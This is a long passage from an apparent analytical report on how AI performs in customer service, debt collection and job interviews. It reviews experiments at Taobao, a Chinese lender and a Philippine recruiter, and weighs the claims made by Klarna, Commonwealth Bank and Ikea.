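The first message can't show how a conversation will develop. Every customer in the emotional group showed frustration or doubt at some point during the chat. Their matches in the control group began in a similar mood, but many presumably stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have lost their temper with a human worker too, perhaps because their payment kept failing. The drop of 0.928 points is therefore partly a difference between angry and calm customers, and probably overstates the harm done by the AI.

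For chats with no escalation, the bias probably favors the AI, because these are its smoothest conversations, while their human-run matches include some that went badly. The AI's chats still received lower ratings, which makes the loss in this group harder to dismiss.

The takeovers that workers initiated themselves are also hard to interpret, because workers chose which chats to enter. They may have picked customers they thought they could still help, or noticed trouble only in chats they happened to be watching. Either way, the results do not show what would happen if a firm ordered supervisors to step in more often.

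### Did supervisors give up on angry customers?

Wang and colleagues offer two connected explanations for the poor results with frustrated customers: workers took over too late, and then they put in less effort. They describe the reduced effort as learned helplessness, a psychological term for when people stop trying because experience has taught them that their actions make no difference. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, makes the same argument in a Tuck School of Business article, saying that workers know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around.

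The chat logs do show a difference in effort, although a modest one:

| After the worker took over | Emotional problem | Technical problem | Worker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent by the worker | 8.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Average response delay | 21.0 seconds | 20.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Share of chats with a proactive worker | 44% | 57% | 57% |
| Quality of solutions, from 1 to 3 | 1.71 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
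| Empathy, from 1 to 3 | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.69 |

A language model produced the scores in the last three rows from the transcripts. Workers counted as proactive if they volunteered explanations or followed up without being asked. They were less likely to do this for frustrated customers and sent them about one fewer message, but expressed as much empathy as in other chats. The difference in response delay between emotional and technical problems is small enough to be due to chance.

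None of this shows what the workers were thinking. An angry customer may have left sooner, giving the worker less time to write, or may already have told the AI everything the worker needed to ask. The pay scheme also gave workers little reason to persist with a difficult eligible chat, whether or not they thought they could succeed. The records are consistent with learned helplessness, but also with workers sensibly putting their effort where it earned a bonus.

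The evidence for late takeover is stronger. In chats that the software escalated for emotional reasons, workers accounted for 43% of the exchanges, compared with 65% after a technical problem. Together with the average number of exchanges after the takeover, these shares suggest that frustrated customers had about seven exchanges with the AI before a worker took over, compared with about three for technical problems and between three and four when workers took over by choice. Customers' messages were also much more negative by the time the software escalated an emotional problem.

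Still, emotional takeovers tend to come later than technical ones. A program that detects frustration cannot react until the customer has shown some, while a request the AI isn't meant to handle may be obvious from the second message. Comparing the two kinds of takeover therefore cannot show how an earlier one would have affected the angry customers. Alibaba could test this by making the program more sensitive in a random half of chats, though that would also send workers to some customers who were happy.

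Detecting frustration early may be harder than recognising that a case needs a person. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) evaluates an AI agent that questions customers and routes them to the right team. More than 90% of its transfers to people were correct, and it made more than 90% of the transfers it should have. But automated ratings of qualities such as empathy and frustration in conversations matched human ratings only about 60% of the time.

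Alibaba could probably build a better alarm today, although it would still miss customers who hide their annoyance. To analyse the 2024 chats, Wang and colleagues used a much newer Alibaba model, which matched human annotators' scores for customer sentiment 87% of the time.

### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

A firm could assign supervision to specialists who do nothing else. Without customers of their own to distract them, they might notice trouble earlier and step in more willingly. However, they would spend their days with customers the AI had failed to help. Lu asks "who wants that?" and suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for anyone who takes the job. Wang and colleagues add that specialists might gradually lose their knowledge of ordinary customer problems, because they would no longer handle cases from start to finish.

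At Taobao, the same workers supervised the AI and served their own customers. This arrangement keeps them in practice and may have led to the higher ratings in chats without the AI. But a worker who is already handling three chats can easily miss that a fourth customer is getting annoyed with the AI.

The experiment did not include specialist supervisors, so it provides no direct evidence for using them. At an eligible share of 5.8%, the AI's chats lowered the overall rating by only 0.024 points, so specialists could add at most that much by preventing the entire loss. The improvement in other chats added 0.086 points. If that improvement is real and depends on mixed roles, Taobao would lose far more by separating the jobs than it could gain.

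The balance would change if the AI handled half the chats, or if mistakes were too costly to tolerate even in a small share of cases. A cheaper change for Taobao would be to extend the quality bonus to eligible chats. That would give mixed-role workers a reason to watch the AI and to keep trying after taking over a chat, without assigning anyone to angry customers all day.

### Newer agents and AI that works alone

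Newer agents can do more than Alibaba's could in 2024. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), who work at the digital bank Nubank, describe five agents there. The agents answer questions about card delivery, card management, credit limits, overdue loans and the bank's products, and pass customers to staff when they cannot help. Nubank measures satisfaction with a net promoter score collected immediately after each contact.

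In randomised tests against earlier versions, all five agents' scores rose, by 4.5 to 40 points. The first card-delivery agent could only search help articles or transfer the customer. Later versions could track a delivery and order a replacement card, and the share of customers who got help without a person rose by 29 percentage points. Nubank also rewrote instructions, added a way to detect frustration and tried newer models, so the effect of each change is hard to separate.

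All five agents still scored below Nubank's expert staff. The gap was 1.1 points for card management and 10 for card delivery, but 23.6 for overdue loans, where customers are more likely to be worried and the calculations are more complicated. These comparisons are not randomised and probably make the AI look better than it is, because staff receive the cases the agents could not solve, including those of customers who are already annoyed. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can raise satisfaction by sending frustrated customers straight to people and leaving the easy cases to the AI.

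A sales experiment gives stronger support to AI working largely alone. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, tested Javo, an agent made by his own company, on 20 websites where staff already answered live chat. Between May and September 2026, the sites randomly offered visitors either the AI or a person. Among visitors who started a chat during staffed hours, 11.26% of those offered the AI and 11.20% of those offered a person bought, booked or became a qualified lead. An AI conversation cost 1.8% as much as one with a person. The AI told visitors that it was an AI, and it could transfer them to a person.

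The agent appears to have sold about as well as human salespeople. But the comparison covers only visitors who chose to chat, and people willing to talk to an AI may differ from those willing to talk to a salesperson. A customer choosing a sofa is also in a different position from one whose refund is missing, because the first can simply leave while the second has to keep dealing with the company.

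*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports older experiments, run in 2023 and 2024 on a large international shopping platform. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%, mainly because a larger share of customers bought something. These customers would otherwise have had no live help, so the figure is not a comparison with human staff. Across the platform's uses of generative AI, newer and less active customers responded most. Returns did not rise and customer ratings did not fall.

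AI can also work without supervision when it has something concrete to offer. In *When AI Decides*, Fang, Yuan and Zhang report a randomised experiment with nearly a million customers of an online shopping platform. The AI examined the evidence and offered some customers a partial refund without a return, while the others had to return the product for a full refund. Customers with the AI option later bought more. The platform paid more in refunds but saved on processing, and made a net gain overall.

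Some customers also showed signs of exploiting the policy. The experiment compares AI decisions under a convenient policy with an inconvenient manual process, so its results don't show whether customers liked the AI or just the chance to keep the product. Human workers with the same power to offer quick refunds might have pleased them just as much.

*Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments* (Wu, 2026), a trial by University of Hong Kong researchers, may help to separate the quality of an AI's answers from customers' feelings about machines. Students were to pose as customers and send 1,228 enquiries to a customer service company, without knowing whether a person or an AI was replying. The trial was due to end on 31 October 2026. If the AI does as well as staff under those conditions, the low ratings for Taobao's unescalated chats would look more like a reaction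 to dealing with a machine. However, students working from a script have no money at stake, so they are unlikely to get as angry as a customer whose payment has failed.

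## AI that speaks first and people who take over or decide

Workers at Taobao often took over a chat only after the customer had become frustrated, and it is uncertain how much of that frustration the AI had caused. Experiments at a Chinese lender and a recruitment firm in the Philippines provide better evidence on how a first conversation with AI affects what follows, because both randomly assigned people to speak to AI or to a person. At the lender, AI called people who were late with a payment, and human callers took over the debts that remained unpaid. At the recruitment firm, AI interviewed job applicants and human recruiters decided whom to hire. The AI was clearly worse than people at collecting debts, but its interviews led to more job offers.

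### Debts above and below 300 yuan

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a company that lends to young online shoppers in China, mostly at 24% interest a year. The data cover more than 22 million late payments from April 2021 onwards. The company sent only text messages and app notifications on the first day after a missed payment, and started calling on the second.

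Its AI callers were much simpler than current ones. They sorted each borrower reply into one of seven categories, such as agreeing to pay or asking for more time, and answered from a script in an obviously synthetic voice. They usually asked for payment within two hours but would accept it by the end of the day. They also warned borrowers about late fees, damaged credit records and further calls. The script was the same on day 2 as on day 200. Human callers also had templates but could depart from them, and they earned more when they collected more.

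Debts with no more than 300 yuan (about $42) left to repay nearly always stayed with AI, while human callers took over larger debts by the sixth day. Choi and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, comparing how much of the overdue amount borrowers repaid on either side of this cut-off, with slightly less weight given to later payments. Someone who owes 299 yuan should be much like someone who owes 301, so if repayment changes sharply at the cut-off, the change of caller is probably the cause.

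After 30 days, borrowers just below the cut-off had repaid 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount than those just above it. The gap was still about 5 points after a year. The long-run gap was widest among borrowers with poor credit scores. Those with good scores may only have needed a reminder, which AI can give as well as a person can.

The gap on the first day of calls is suspiciously large. AI still handled about 80% of cases just above the cut-off that day, so only a fifth of borrowers there had a human caller, yet the two sides of the cut-off already differed by 4 points. To produce that difference, human callers would have had to collect about 20 points more than AI (4 / 0.2), more than twice the effect in the company's randomised test. The company may have given its human callers the cases where they would help most, or treated tiny debts differently in other ways, so the randomised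 test deserves more weight.

### Four days of AI calls and a year of human ones

Each month, the company randomly selected 10% of larger debts for the test and split them in half. People called the borrowers in one half from the start, while AI called those in the other half from day 2 to day 5 and people took over on day 6. Choi and colleagues looked at borrowers who were late for the second time, because the company always gave first-time cases to people.

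| Days after the payment was due | Shortfall among borrowers first called by AI, in percentage points of the overdue amount |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 0.7 |

Human callers closed most of the repayment gap within days, but the rest barely narrowed in a year. On an overdue payment of 1,128 yuan, the average across all the company's late cases, 0.7 points is only about 8 yuan, or just over a dollar. It is still surprising that four days of AI calls made any difference after almost a year of calls from people.

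Choi and colleagues checked whether any weak first call would have done the same lasting harm. Borrowers first called at a weekend repaid 1.5 points less that day, and those first called by a junior employee repaid 1.1 points less. Both differences disappeared within days, which suggests that some of the harm is specific to AI. But these human callers were only slightly worse than usual, while the AI was far worse. The AI's lasting shortfall was about 8% of its shortfall on day 2. If the same proportion of the weekend shortfall lasted, it would lower repayment by about 0.1 points after a year, which would be very hard to detect. Choi and colleagues accept that an equally ineffective human caller might have done as much harm.

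Borrowers first called by AI were also more likely to miss later payments. Of the borrowers called only by people, 60% missed the next monthly payment, and the rate was 2.3 percentage points higher among those first called by AI. The difference was still 1.3 points for the twelfth payment. Choi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of alienation from the company.

Another possible explanation is that some borrowers missed more payments partly because they expected AI to call first again. The company kept borrowers in their original groups when they fell behind again, so those in the AI group may have learned that paying late meant a few days of robot calls they could easily ignore. If so, a firm could probably reduce the extra missed payments by having a person make the first call next time. This explanation fits the original debt less well, since people had already taken over its collection.

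### Promises made to a machine

Both the AI and the human callers tried to get borrowers to promise to pay, because people dislike breaking promises. In the first call each borrower answered on day 2, about 44% promised the AI that they would pay, and the share was about 21 percentage points higher with human callers. Borrowers who promised a person were also 20 points more likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who promised the AI.

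Borrowers who promise to pay are probably keener to pay in the first place, so a fairer test compares them with borrowers who spoke to the same kind of caller and promised nothing. Making a promise was associated with a chance of paying that day that was 25 percentage points higher when the caller was a person, but only 13 points higher when the caller was the AI.

The AI's record-keeping could explain part of this difference. A research assistant read 200 transcripts and agreed with the AI on 84 of the 100 it labelled as promises and 95 of the 100 it labelled as having none. If these mistakes were unrelated to who paid, they would shrink the AI's measured figure to 0.79 of its true size (0.84 − 0.05). The true figure would then be about 16 points, still well below 25. Human callers also counted promises to pay by the end of the next day, while the AI counted only same-day promises, which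 should have made the human figure lower.

Promises to the AI seem to have been weaker. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to a machine and less ashamed of letting it down. The comparison can't prove this, because a caller who explains the consequences well may both win a promise and persuade the borrower to pay, even if the promise has no effect.

Other differences between the calls suggest that the AI conversed poorly as well as exerting weak moral pressure. AI calls lasted 28 seconds on average, about half as long as human calls at the same time of day. Early hang-ups do not explain the gap, because borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds. Human calls also varied much more in length, perhaps because people adapted to complicated cases.

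Human callers did try harder, calling each borrower about 1.4 more times on day 2 and leaving less time between calls. Choi and colleagues compared the results of human callers with different calling habits and estimate that the shorter intervals explain 1.7 points of the 8.8-point gap on that day.

### What repayment leaves out

Choi and colleagues had no customer ratings, and money collected is a poor substitute for them. One of the callers' most effective methods was to phone a borrower's "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues. Until April 2022, human callers made far more of these calls through day 4 than the AI did. The company then stopped all such calls before day 5, and the AI's shortfall through day 4 fell from 13.3 to 9.4 points. The human advantage had evidently come partly from embarrassing borrowers in front of family and colleagues, so borrowers may well have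 preferred the AI even though it collected less.

AI could also be good value for the company despite collecting less. After Choi and colleagues subtracted callers' pay, the long-run difference was no longer statistically significant if every debt counted equally. If larger debts counted for more, the AI still left the company about 0.4 points worse off. This calculation leaves out the cost of recruiting, training and managing more than 2,000 callers, and the cost of developing the AI.

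### Job interviews by AI

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested a much newer system in a different kind of conversation, the job interview. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and 67,056 were eligible for the experiment. A computer randomly assigned 40,103 applicants to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human one, and let the remaining 13,396 choose.

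The AI, named Anna, used a language model to speak to applicants by phone. It told them at the start that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. Anna followed the same guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics, and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of English and reasoning. A recruiter reviewed the recording, transcript and test scores and decided whether to make an offer, which makes the human in the loop a gate.

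| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

AI interviews produced about one more offer and one more new employee for every 100 applicants. In a survey of the firm's recruiters, 61% had predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality, and only 15% that they would lead to more offers.

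AI interviews led to more hires, who were about as likely to stay for a month as those hired after human interviews. Among people who started work, 2,172 of 2,653 in the AI group and 626 of 763 in the human group stayed that long, which is 82% in both cases. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's university, describes people interviewed by AI as 6% more likely to stay for a month once they had accepted the offer and started work, but the 6% applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

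This is still a good result for the AI. If its interviews had only made weak applicants look good, the extra hires should have failed the employers' checks or left sooner. In the latest version of the study, first posted in July 2026, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that hired workers' productivity did not decline. However, a month is a short time to judge an employee. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the experiment, although the firm had no role in the analysis.

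### Why the AI's interviews led to more offers

The AI was more thorough, covering at least ten topics in half of its interviews, while recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. According to the transcripts, recruiters ended about 25% of interviews early because the applicant seemed not to meet a requirement, such as living close enough to the workplace, compared with about 7% for the AI. Some of the applicants whom recruiters dismissed early may have proved suitable in a longer interview.

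In the 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel call the AI's advantage "controlled variance". Different recruiters ask different questions, and the same recruiter may skip some when busy, so two applicants of equal ability can leave quite different records. An AI that covers the same topics each time reduces this variation while still responding to what each applicant says. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation between interview content and job offers, so it is weaker than the evidence that offers rose.

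*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tests more cleanly whether an AI interview gives recruiters useful information. The researchers ran two experiments on micro1, a recruitment platform where two of them worked. In one, all 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the resulting reports. A hiring manager who did not know which recruiters had seen them then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. The pass rate was 46% for candidates chosen with the report and 29% for those chosen from CVs and an automated CV score. The difference of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so its size is very uncertain.

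The AI interview at micro1 added 30 to 40 minutes to the application process, and about 75% of invited applicants did not complete it. Aka and colleagues found that those who did were more likely to have a new job five months later, even if they had failed the interview, which suggests that they were more serious about changing jobs. A firm may be happy with this filter, but the burden falls on the applicants, and other firms may lose people they want. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), cited by Aka and colleagues, found that requiring applicants to record answers for AI to assess cut the number who continued by about 53%. The best qualified applicants, and women, were especially likely to drop out.

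### How recruiters judged interviews they had not conducted

Recruiters at PSG gave AI interviews slightly higher scores than human interviews, an average of 2.01 against 1.90 on a three-point scale. Almost all the difference arose because fewer people got the lowest score. But recruiters relied less on the AI interview scores when deciding whom to offer a job. A score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points after a human interview and 7 after an AI interview. They gave somewhat more weight to the English test after AI interviews.

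This does not look like automation bias, because recruiters who were accepting the AI's work without much thought would be unlikely to shift their attention to an independent test. They may have been sensibly cautious about a conversation they had not heard live. Or recruiters who conduct an interview may decide during it and then give a matching score, which would make their own scores look more influential than they were. The experiment doesn't show whether relying less on the AI interviews made their decisions more accurate.

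Review took longer after AI interviews. For successful applicants who interviewed remotely, the median time from interview to offer was 6.69 days after an AI interview and 2.58 days after a human one. The AI reached applicants sooner, in 0.32 days instead of 0.51, but this saved only a few hours. The median hire took 22 days from application to first day at work with AI and 19 without. These figures measure waiting time, not how long recruiters spent on each case. A recruiter who has just finished an interview already knows most of what she needs to decide, while an AI interview has to wait until someone has time to review it.

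Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, compared with $2.48 for a human one at wages in the Philippines. Their comparison covers only the interviews, so any saving will shrink or disappear if recruiters need more time to review those done by AI.

The experiment provides no support for shortening the queue by letting AI make the decision too. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, examined 40 works on AI in recruitment and found none that established that AI could safely make final hiring decisions.

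### What applicants thought of it

Applicants were about as satisfied with AI interviewers as with human ones. Asked how likely they were to recommend the firm, on a scale from 1 to 10, they gave an average of 8.97 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one, a difference that could easily be chance. They found the AI less natural to talk to, but fewer of them said it had discriminated against them because of their gender (about 3%, compared with about 6% for human interviewers).

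Only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it, so the ratings have the same weakness as those at Taobao. Applicants might also have given polite answers because they hoped for a job. Jabarian and Henkel tested for this by sending some surveys before the hiring decision and some after it, and found no sign that the timing changed the answers.

In 7% of the AI's interviews the system failed for technical reasons, and in another 5% the applicant refused to go on talking to an AI. The offer rates in the table include these applicants, and the AI still did better overall. A firm could probably get even better results by passing them straight to a recruiter.

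When applicants were offered a choice, 78% of those who made one picked the AI. Convenience must be part of the reason, because the AI could interview them at any hour, including immediately. But 69% of those who had come to a recruitment centre in person also chose it, and saving time was probably less of a concern for them. The setup may have favoured the AI a little among remote applicants, since the AI called those who did not choose promptly, explained how it worked and asked them to decide.

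Applicants who chose the AI interviewer had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a person. Perhaps weaker applicants expected a machine to be less judgemental. Because the two groups differ, a firm that offers a choice shouldn't compare them to find out which interviewer is better.

### Why AI failed with borrowers and did well with applicants

The age of the technology is an obvious difference. Anna could respond to what people said, while the AI debt callers dated from about 2021 and could only choose among prepared replies. Choi and colleagues found some improvement over a series of upgrades. A version introduced in September 2021 collected 3 points more by day 5 than the April version. However, human callers collected about 2 points less on day 6, because fewer easy cases were left for them, and the lasting damage did not measurably shrink. The upgrades mainly improved speech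 recognition, so they are a poor guide to what a language model would achieve.

Newer work on debt collection does not settle the matter. *Everyone is unique* (2026) tested language models in simulated negotiations with borrowers of varied personalities, and most of the models succeeded less than 75% of the time. The simulated borrowers had no money to lose and could not feel guilty about breaking a promise. Some AI callers may remain scripted for legal reasons. In *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026) built a Thai debt collection agent that uses a language model but speaks only approved sentences, because the law dictates much of what a collector must say and in what order.

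The request probably matters more. An applicant wants the job and has every reason to give full answers, whoever is asking, while a late borrower is being pressed to pay. Choi and colleagues mention a 2019 experiment by Luo and others in which borrowers stood to gain from an attractive loan renewal, and even the AI callers of that time were as good as proficient human staff at getting them to accept it. However, the AI's success rate fell by 80% if it began by disclosing that it was an AI. Anna disclosed this to every applicant and still did well, so people do not always react badly to knowing that they are talking to a machine.

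It also helps that Anna only had to gather information. Consistency is useful in an interviewer because the recruiter can compare applicants more fairly if they have all answered the same questions. It is less useful for persuading people, since a borrower who has lost her job needs a different conversation from one who forgot the payment date. The recruiter can also correct for a poor interview by giving more weight to the test, but a debt collector who takes over on day 6 cannot undo the calls the borrower has already had.

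Having a choice can't explain the higher offer rates, because those rates come from applicants who couldn't choose their interviewer. Choice might affect satisfaction, especially for the few who refuse to speak to an AI.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. A lender could replace its scripted callers with a current language model for a random half of its late borrowers, then ask both halves how they felt about the calls. A recruitment firm could have Anna, the AI interviewer, phone candidates who are hesitating over a job offer. If Anna persuaded candidates as well as it interviews them, the poor results in debt collection would seem to come more from old technology than from asking people for something they would rather not do.

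## Klarna and Commonwealth Bank: replacing support staff and reversing course

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets online shoppers pay later or in instalments, and Commonwealth Bank, the largest bank in Australia, both announced that AI was doing the work of customer service staff. Both later admitted that they had gone too far. Neither company published anything like the experiments at Taobao or the Philippine recruitment firm to show that customers disliked the AI, and the dates and figures suggest other explanations for the reversals.

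### What Klarna claimed in February 2024

Klarna built its AI assistant with OpenAI and announced the first month's results in February 2024. OpenAI's *Klarna is using AI to revolutionize personal shopping, customer service* reports that the assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and that its satisfaction score was on par with that of human staff. Repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

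The AI and the human staff received equal satisfaction scores, but people probably handled most of the difficult cases, as at Nubank. They might have scored higher than the AI on the same cases.

The fall in repeat enquiries is also ambiguous. OpenAI doesn't say how soon a customer had to come back to be counted, or which earlier period Klarna used for comparison. TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* suggests some customers may have stayed away because they didn't want to deal with a chatbot again.

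Klarna also said that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. It did not explain how it calculated this number, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Dividing 2.3 million conversations by 700 gives about 3,300 per worker in a month, or more than 150 per working day. At 11 minutes each, those would take about 29 hours. Perhaps Klarna's staff handled four chats at once, or the 11 minutes included waiting time. Many of the AI's conversations may also have been simple enough for a person to finish much faster.

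### Klarna did not dismiss and rehire 700 people

The figure of 700 support workers in accounts of Klarna's AI assistant was an estimate of workload. Klarna never said that it had dismissed that many people because of the assistant, although in some retellings it dismissed 700 workers, replaced them with AI and then hired them back.

The confusion may come from earlier layoffs. Klarna cut 10% of its workforce, around 650 people, in May 2022 and laid off another 100 that September, according to Sifted, a news site about European start-ups. Both rounds came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In a statement quoted by TechRadar, Klarna said the 700 figure had no connection with the May 2022 layoffs.

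In 2023, before the assistant existed, Klarna moved many support jobs to other companies. It first transferred about 250 customer service workers to Foundever, which runs call centres. It then announced it would outsource about 500 jobs in ten markets to Foundever and the consultancy Accenture, as Payments Dive reported. A spokesperson said these employees would keep their roles, salaries and teams. In an October notice to Ohio officials, Klarna (2023) listed customer service and fraud prevention among the work it was outsourcing.

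Some of the people whose work the AI took over may therefore have been employees of Klarna's suppliers, and any jobs the suppliers cut as a result would not appear in Klarna's own staff numbers. The transfers also make those numbers a poor guide to the effect of AI. Klarna reported in February 2026 that its headcount had fallen by 49% since the end of 2022, but that fall includes anyone who moved to Foundever and kept answering the same customers.

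Klarna had also largely stopped hiring, except for engineers, and a company that doesn't replace leavers can shrink quickly without dismissing anyone. Hogg (2024), in *Klarna froze hiring because of AI*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that AI did not directly explain the fall in headcount in 2023, though it was by then affecting recruitment.

### What changed at Klarna in 2025

In September 2025, as Klarna prepared to list its shares in New York, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, reconsidered its use of AI to cut costs. "We probably over indexed a little bit on that," he said in Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025), and added that Klarna had spent six months correcting course. Reuters took him to mean that Klarna had cut costs at the expense of its service and products.

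His remarks covered much more than customer service, since Klarna had also used AI to produce marketing campaigns and replace business software. Reuters found just over two dozen vacancies across the whole company, which had reported 3,800 employees the year before. Klarna was hiring again, but for far fewer than the 700 jobs in the popular story.

Klarna piloted a new customer service arrangement in which people could log in and take enquiries when demand rose, much as Uber drivers choose when to work. Sacra's investor note *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes Klarna looking for these workers among its own customers, who already know the product. Siemiatkowski said in mid-2025 that people would provide a premium service while AI answered the easy questions. This is still a hybrid deployment, with human attention moved to the customers or problems Klarna considers most valuable.

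In November 2025 Siemiatkowski told investors that Klarna's AI was doing the work of more than 853 full-time staff and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025), a customer service news site. Klarna was expanding the AI while adding people, so "reversal" describes its hiring policy better than its use of AI.

Klarna's accounts roughly indicate how much the whole effort saved. Fintech Takes, a financial technology newsletter, took annual customer service and operations costs from the company's share prospectus. The later figures come from Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) and its third-quarter results, published in November (Klarna, 2026).

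| Period | Customer service and operations costs | Average per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million | $72 million |
| 2023 | $240 million | $60 million |
| 2024 | $203 million | $51 million |
| January to September 2025 | $155 million | $52 million |
| January to September 2026 | $166 million | $55 million |

Costs fell by $47 million in 2023, before the assistant launched, and by $37 million in 2024, when it ran for most of the year. Fintech Takes concludes that generative AI may explain less of the saving than Klarna implied in its publicity. Outsourcing and the hiring freeze could also have contributed, but the prospectus figures don't separate their effects.

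These costs have risen slightly since 2024. In the first nine months of 2026 they were 7% higher than a year earlier, partly because of exchange rates. The number of active customers also grew by about 7%, so the cost per customer barely changed. Klarna presumably calculated the $60 million it says it saved by comparing its spending with what it would have spent on more staff, because its actual spending did not fall by anything close to that amount in 2025.

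Klarna does not appear to have published data showing that customer satisfaction fell. In its one public comparison, from February 2024, the AI scored level with staff on satisfaction, and its results for the second and third quarters of 2026 contain no satisfaction figures. Siemiatkowski may have seen a decline in internal data, or he may have been responding to complaints or to his own experience of the service.

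### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said AI had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, but the union disputed that figure, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*.

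Workers gave a very different account. The Finance Sector Union says in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that call volumes were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. It took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

Both sides could have been right about the calls. If the bot answered 2,000 calls a week while customers made 3,000 more, staff would still have had 1,000 extra calls to answer. The bank could truthfully say that the bot had reduced the calls reaching staff, yet still need more people on the phones than before. An estimate of calls avoided is useful for staffing decisions only alongside a forecast of how many calls will remain.

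Even if the 2,000 figure was correct, it does not seem to justify 45 job cuts. In Australia's standard 38-hour full-time week, 45 people work 1,710 hours, or 51 minutes for each of the 2,000 calls. If staff spent only half their time on calls, each call would still have to last about 26 minutes. In Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025), a bank spokesman said that the technology was automating simple queries. Simple queries rarely take that long. The bank may have expected the bot to take many more calls later, or may have had other reasons to think that the team was too large.

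The bank reversed the job cuts on 21 August. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that declaring the jobs redundant had been an "error". According to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), which summarises a report in the Australian Financial Review, the bank conceded that workloads had increased. Its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said it had apologised. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports that the 45 workers could keep their jobs, move to another role at the bank or leave.

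Commonwealth Bank also began a review of its internal processes, according to The Market Online. The Finance Sector Union announced another Fair Work hearing for 25 August and asked members to report heavier workloads and jobs lost to AI or to cheaper staff abroad.

Neither side published customer ratings, waiting times or repeat contacts. The bank admitted misjudging how many staff it needed, but that doesn't show how well the voice bot served customers. Customers may have been content with the bot and annoyed only by long waits for a person. Or they may have disliked the bot and phoned again, which would help explain the rising calls.

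### Ikea found other work for its staff

Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, launched a chatbot called Billie in 2021 and began training call centre workers as interior design advisers. By June 2023 it had trained 8,500 of them, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail (2023). In Britain, customers paid £25 for a video call of 45 to 60 minutes and a list of suggested products. For £125, they could have three workspace consultations, with a floor plan and 3D images. Asked whether AI would reduce the number of employees, an Ingka executive said the company was not seeing that "right now", RTÉ reported.

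Billie saved Ingka nearly €13 million by 2023 and handled about 3.2 million conversations, according to PYMNTS's *IKEA Turned 8,500 Call Agents Into Design Consultants*. Sources disagree on what the often repeated figure of 47% measures. PYMNTS says it is the share of all customer enquiries that Billie handled, while CX Today, a trade publication, says it is the share of Billie's users whom the chatbot could help. PYMNTS's total would include people who phoned and never used the chatbot. CX Today, citing Fortune, adds that the figure has since risen to 74%.

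CX Today reports that Ikea's sales through its remote centres rose from €1.08 billion to €1.25 billion in its last financial year. The €170 million increase is far larger than the savings from Billie, but it is revenue, not profit, and some of these customers would have bought their kitchens anyway. It is unclear how many of the 8,500 workers now give design advice full time, since CX Today says they also handle complex service enquiries.

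Ikea avoided the kind of mistake Commonwealth Bank made by retraining its support staff. If Billie had performed worse than expected, Ingka would still have employed people who knew how to handle customers' calls. But retraining depended on having something else for them to sell. A furniture company can charge for interior design advice, while a bank may find it harder to come up with a paid service that former support staff could provide.

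### Why these decisions are weak evidence about customers

Managers can change course without knowing how the AI affected customers. Alibaba's randomised trial could link lower ratings in eligible chats to its supervised agent. Klarna, however, introduced its assistant soon after outsourcing part of its support work and stopping most hiring, so if service got worse, any of these changes could be responsible.

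The executives also had reasons to describe events as they did. In 2024 Klarna was preparing to sell shares, and an AI that did the work of 700 people made it look efficient. In September 2025 Siemiatkowski told Reuters that investors would care about growth and what Klarna offered its customers, and little about its savings on software. The admission that cost-cutting had gone too far suited that message. It still deserves some weight, because chief executives seldom volunteer that a project they championed has damaged their service. But it doesn't show how large the damage was or which customers were affected.

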